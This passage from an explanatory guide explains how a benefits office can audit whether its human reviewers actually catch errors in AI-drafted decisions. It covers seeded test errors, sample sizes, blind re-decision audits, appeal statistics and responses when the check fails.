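A benefits office's quality officer could start with a closed claim like that of Joan, whose savings looked too high. The officer withholds the mother's letter from the software and asks for a new draft. The software writes a refusal in its usual style, but the reviewer's file still contains the letter. *Beyond Accuracy* applied the same principle to testing AI overseers. Each wrong recommendation broke exactly one requirement, and the evidence of the error was always available, so nobody could blame a missed error on missing information.

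Someone other than the person who planted an error should check that it is one. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tested whether AI models could find flaws in experiments, had reviewers compare each original design with the altered one and choose the sounder. The reviewers were then shown the planted flaw and asked whether it was fair and consequential. Two experienced officials could check the drafts the same way, and the office could discard any error they disputed.

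The mix of errors matters because reviewers catch miscopied numbers much more often than mistakes in applying the rules. An office that seeds only miscopied numbers could report a catch rate of 80 per cent while its reviewers miss most letters like the one from Joan's mother. The test should also include drafts the office has verified as correct, to measure how often reviewers introduce errors into them.

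If the AI checks officials' verdicts, the auditor seeds unfounded requests for re-evaluation and counts how often officials change a correct verdict because of them. This test doesn't cover wrong verdicts that the AI never flags, so the auditor also needs to re-decide some unflagged cases.

### How many seeded errors are enough

The usual formula for estimating a proportion is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²

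where *n* is the number of seeded errors, *p* is the expected catch rate and 1.96 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence. For a catch rate near 80 per cent and a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.01, or about 62. If reviewers catch 50 of the 62, the office can be reasonably confident that the true rate lies between about 71 and 90 per cent. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes 246 seeded errors, and an office that wants a separate rate for each kind of error needs a full sample of each.

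If 3 per cent of files contained a seeded error, ten reviewers who each handle 30 files a day would review 62 seeded errors in about seven working days. Pryce alone would need about 69, by which time his workload or the software might have changed.

Ranking individuals takes even more tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for anyone, and reaching that took an average of 214 images. At Pryce's pace, 214 images would take about a year of work. The numbers depend on how much reviewers differ, but an office will rarely have enough seeded errors to judge one person fairly.

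### Safeguards, and reviewers who spot the tests

A false verdict planted to test reviewers must never reach a claimant. An airport can add an image of a gun to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag because the screener learns the truth within seconds, but in a benefits office, a fault in the test software could send a claimant a letter with an invented refusal. Using closed claims with altered names helps, because nobody is waiting for the result. The office should also give each test case a marker that reviewers can't see and that stops the software from finalising it.

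Staff should know that the office deliberately plants errors in some files, but not when or in which ones. The airport's screeners know that the system monitors them. Officials who discovered a secret test would have reason to distrust the next change their managers proposed.

The office should not use the results to punish individuals. Airports are stricter. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score too low, which is easier to justify when each person is tested hundreds of times. In a benefits office, a reviewer who fears missing a planted error may also start rejecting sound drafts, and if those drafts are awards, claimants lose money they were entitled to. The office can still show each reviewer privately which errors they missed. If someone approves files without opening them, a manager can act on the log alone.

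The main objection to seeding is that reviewers learn to recognise the tests. Airports have this problem. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners rated 600 projected images, and 34 per cent looked artificial or showed an unlikely situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 per cent when the system projected the threat onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8 per cent when it projected the threat onto a bag or suitcase. The study warns that screeners might learn to look for signs of a fake image instead of weapons.

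In an office, the clue could be an outdated form or a date that doesn't match the bank statement. After each round, the quality officer can ask reviewers which files they thought were seeded. Any seeded files they can pick out should not count. Planted errors can also become too easy to spot, and Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90 per cent. These precautions only reduce the problem, so an office also needs a test without planted errors.

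### Deciding the same claims again without the draft

The auditor takes a random sample of claims on which the reviewing official agreed with the AI. A second official receives each original file, without the draft or the first official's verdict, and decides the claim afresh. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

*Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) describes a good example of a blind audit, although the audit checked research data rather than live verdicts. Three people examined each of 400 randomly chosen pairs of cases without seeing the expected result, the AI models' judgments or one another's answers. They then resolved their disagreements by checking the text, and recorded their reasons.

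In the earlier example, an office had 10,000 drafts, 500 of them wrong, and its reviewers agreed with 9,510. If the auditor re-decides 200 of those 9,510 and finds four wrong, or 2 per cent, that suggests the reviewers missed about 190 errors in all. If an audit of the overrides shows that 300 corrected real errors, the catch rate is 300 ÷ (300 + 190), or 61 per cent.

This method uses real errors, which reviewers can't recognise as tests, but it is imprecise. Four wrong verdicts in 200 could come from a true rate of about 0.5 to 5 per cent, so the catch rate could be anywhere from roughly 40 to 85 per cent. Seeded errors measure the catch rate more precisely, but only on artificial cases. If the two results differ widely, the seeded errors probably don't resemble the real ones.

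The auditor can also test whether the drafts influence reviewers by having officials who haven't seen them re-decide a random sample of all claims, including overridden ones. If these officials reach a different outcome from the draft in 12 per cent of claims, while reviewers override only 3 per cent, the drafts are probably swaying the reviewers.

That comparison is useful when nobody can be sure which verdict was right. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a hiring system that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, below the provider's 80 per cent threshold, but someone still has to judge whether this reflects unfairness. For discretionary verdicts, the auditor should have two officials decide some of the same files blind, to see how often careful people disagree anyway.

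Auditors need to sample awards and refusals separately. In the ICO's recruitment example, a sample of mostly promising applications would not have shown how the manager treated the rest. Such an audit also can't replace the confirmation step. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of its draft guidance on automated decision-making, says that ad hoc spot checks aren't sufficient because the unchecked decisions have had no meaningful human involvement.

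### Comparing reviewers and counting reversals

If the office assigns claims at random, its reviewers should have similar override rates. A reviewer who overrides far less often than colleagues may be rubber-stamping, while a much higher rate may mean the reviewer is introducing errors into correct drafts. But chance alone produces large differences. A reviewer with 200 files and a true override rate of 3 per cent would typically make between 2 and 11 overrides, so the auditor needs several months of data. The auditor should also compare only cases with similar stakes, because reviewers look harder at serious ones.

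When one reviewer stands out, the auditor can re-decide a sample of that person's cases. The ICO advises having a process to re-review or overturn decisions in case there is "one rogue human reviewer". However, comparing reviewers won't reveal rubber-stamping if they all do it to the same extent.

Appeals provide evidence from outside the office. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) advises organisations that automate decisions to monitor the reviews people request, since frequent reversals may mean the system is faulty. Frequent reversals may also indicate a fault when a person confirmed the verdicts. The auditor should separate appeals that succeeded on the original file from those that succeeded on new evidence, which the reviewer couldn't have considered.

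Few people appeal, though, and those who do aren't typical. Suppose the office refuses 1,000 claims, 50 people appeal and 20 win. The office could cite the 2 per cent of refusals overturned, and a critic the 40 per cent of appeals that succeeded, but neither figure is the error rate, because nobody has rechecked the other 950 refusals. If the auditor re-decides 100 of those and finds five wrong, there are probably about 48 more wrong refusals, over twice as many as the appeals corrected.

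A fall in appeals isn't necessarily good news, because people may not know the procedure or may fear the consequences of using it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* mentions both possibilities and recommends testing whether people can actually use the procedure and whether the same errors recur.

### What to do when the check fails

The office should write down the pass mark before the test. The ICO expects a test plan to state the sampling method and size, the target accuracy and the tolerance, and expects senior managers to see the results. Suppose the office wants reviewers to catch 80 per cent of errors and sets the pass mark at 44 or more of 62 seeded errors. Reviewers whose true catch rate is 80 per cent would fail about 3 per cent of the time, and those whose true rate is only 60 per cent would pass about 5 per cent of the time.

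If the check fails a test, the office should immediately stop using it to finalise verdicts. It can't leave claims waiting, because claimants like Joan still have rent to pay. Officials should decide these claims from the original files, without AI drafts, starting with the most urgent.

The office should then re-review the cases decided since the last test it passed, because it has no good evidence about when the check stopped working. If it passed in January, failed in July and handles 10,000 drafts a year, it would have about 5,000 cases to re-review, which would take 1,667 hours at 20 minutes each. Testing every three months would halve both figures. Refusals should come first, since those claimants may be going without money they are owed. If reviewers missed only one kind of seeded error, and the sample included enough of the other kinds, the office can search for the claims affected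 by that kind of error and re-review them before the rest.

The remedy depends on the cause. If the log shows hurried reviews, the office should reduce the workload. Reviewers who had enough time but accepted plausible drafts may do better if they decide first and the AI only checks their verdicts. Those who noticed errors but left the drafts unchanged may lack real authority to disagree, so the auditor should ask them about it.

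The next test needs new seeded errors, because reviewers will have heard about the old ones. It may also need to be larger, because two tests of 62 can differ by up to about 15 percentage points by chance, so a rise from 60 to 70 per cent isn't convincing evidence of improvement. Managers also shouldn't keep repeating the test until reviewers pass. Reviewers who catch only 60 per cent of errors would have nearly a one-in-five chance of passing at least once in four attempts without improving.

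A pass also stops being good evidence when the model, the rules or the mix of cases changes, so the office should test again after any of these changes. A new model may make fewer errors, but ones that are harder to spot. A new rule on joint accounts may make last year's planted errors irrelevant, and an increase in self-employed claimants may bring in business accounts that reviewers have never had to read. The office will know when the rules change, and it will know when the model changes if the supplier's contract requires notice of every update. The mix of cases can change gradually, so the office should decide in advance how large a change will trigger a new test, such as a five-point rise in any category's share of claims.

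The office should run the test before a new model or rule takes effect. Reviewing 62 seeded errors at 20 minutes each takes about 21 hours of staff time. Staff also need time to prepare the errors and to review enough ordinary drafts that the errors don't stand out. If the supplier updates its model every week, the office will probably have to skip most of the updates.
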